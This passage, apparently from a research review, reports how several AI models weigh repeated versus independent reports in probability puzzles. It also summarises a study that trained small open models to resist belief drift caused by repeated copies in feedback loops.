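| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | −0.044 | 0 |
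| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | −0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | −0.030 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | +0.014 | +0.003 |

Without the instruction to follow the rule, Opus and Sol gave the exact answer, to within 0.001, in almost every puzzle. With it, they gave the rule's answers instead of the correct ones. Haiku overcounted agreeing reports from one source at every level of dependence. At δ = 1 it treated three copies as worth 2.9 reports, so the rule helped there. Luna's answers usually stayed too close to the prior. It rarely followed the rule exactly, but the instruction improved its answers by moving them towards the evidence. How closely a model follows the rule is therefore a poor guide to whether the rule helps.

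A different note did almost no harm. It told the models that a copy adds no new information, and that the value of other reports from one source depends on how they came about. It never increased any of the four models' average error by more than 0.0002, but at δ = 1 it helped Haiku much less than the rule did.

The models' near-perfect results depend on having the numbers. In a follow-up with 998 of the puzzles, the researchers withheld δ and the two probabilities behind it, and described the degree of dependence only in words. Opus then matched the exact answer in 319 puzzles and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the numbers. Not all of the misses are mistakes, because the exact answer uses information that the models no longer had. But participants in the school and fire studies also received only a verbal description.

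### Training models to tell a copy from a new observation

The other common problem is news that comes back to a model after other people or programs have repeated it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to handle this. Each prompt contains a prior, a record of how often each source has been right, and a set of reports. Each report states whether it is a new observation or passes on an earlier one, and links to the report it came from.

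The correct belief depends on the distinct observations, regardless of how many reports mention each one. Two separate observations by one source both count, but the second usually adds less than an equally good observation from a new source, because it depends on the same source's reliability as the first.

Huang and colleagues trained one version of each model only to give the right probability for individual prompts. They trained a second version on related prompts as well. This version had to keep its answer the same when a prompt added only repetitions, and change it by the right amount when a prompt added a new observation, regardless of earlier repetitions.

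After eight rounds of repetition with no new evidence, the log-odds of the ordinary Qwen model's answers had drifted by 1.01 on average, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.73. With the additional training, the drift was 0.09. Phi's drift fell from 1.11 to 0.12. Errors in responding to new observations fell by 41% for Qwen and 44% for Phi.

A model could also stop drifting by ignoring every new report. To test for this, the researchers compared pairs of prompts in which the same author reports the same result, once as a copy and once as a new observation. The ordinary Qwen model's answers to the two prompts differed by only about 3% of the correct amount, while the retrained model's differed by about 78%. The ordinary models had made little use of the statement that a report was a copy.

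In a simulation, the models' confidence determined how many people repeated their answers back to them, which is the kind of loop that produces data incest. The additional training reduced the drift in this loop too, for both models. The simulation used a fixed rule for how people respond to a confident model, so it does not show how real users would behave. The models also had a correct link for every report, and Huang and colleagues did not test them with missing or false links.
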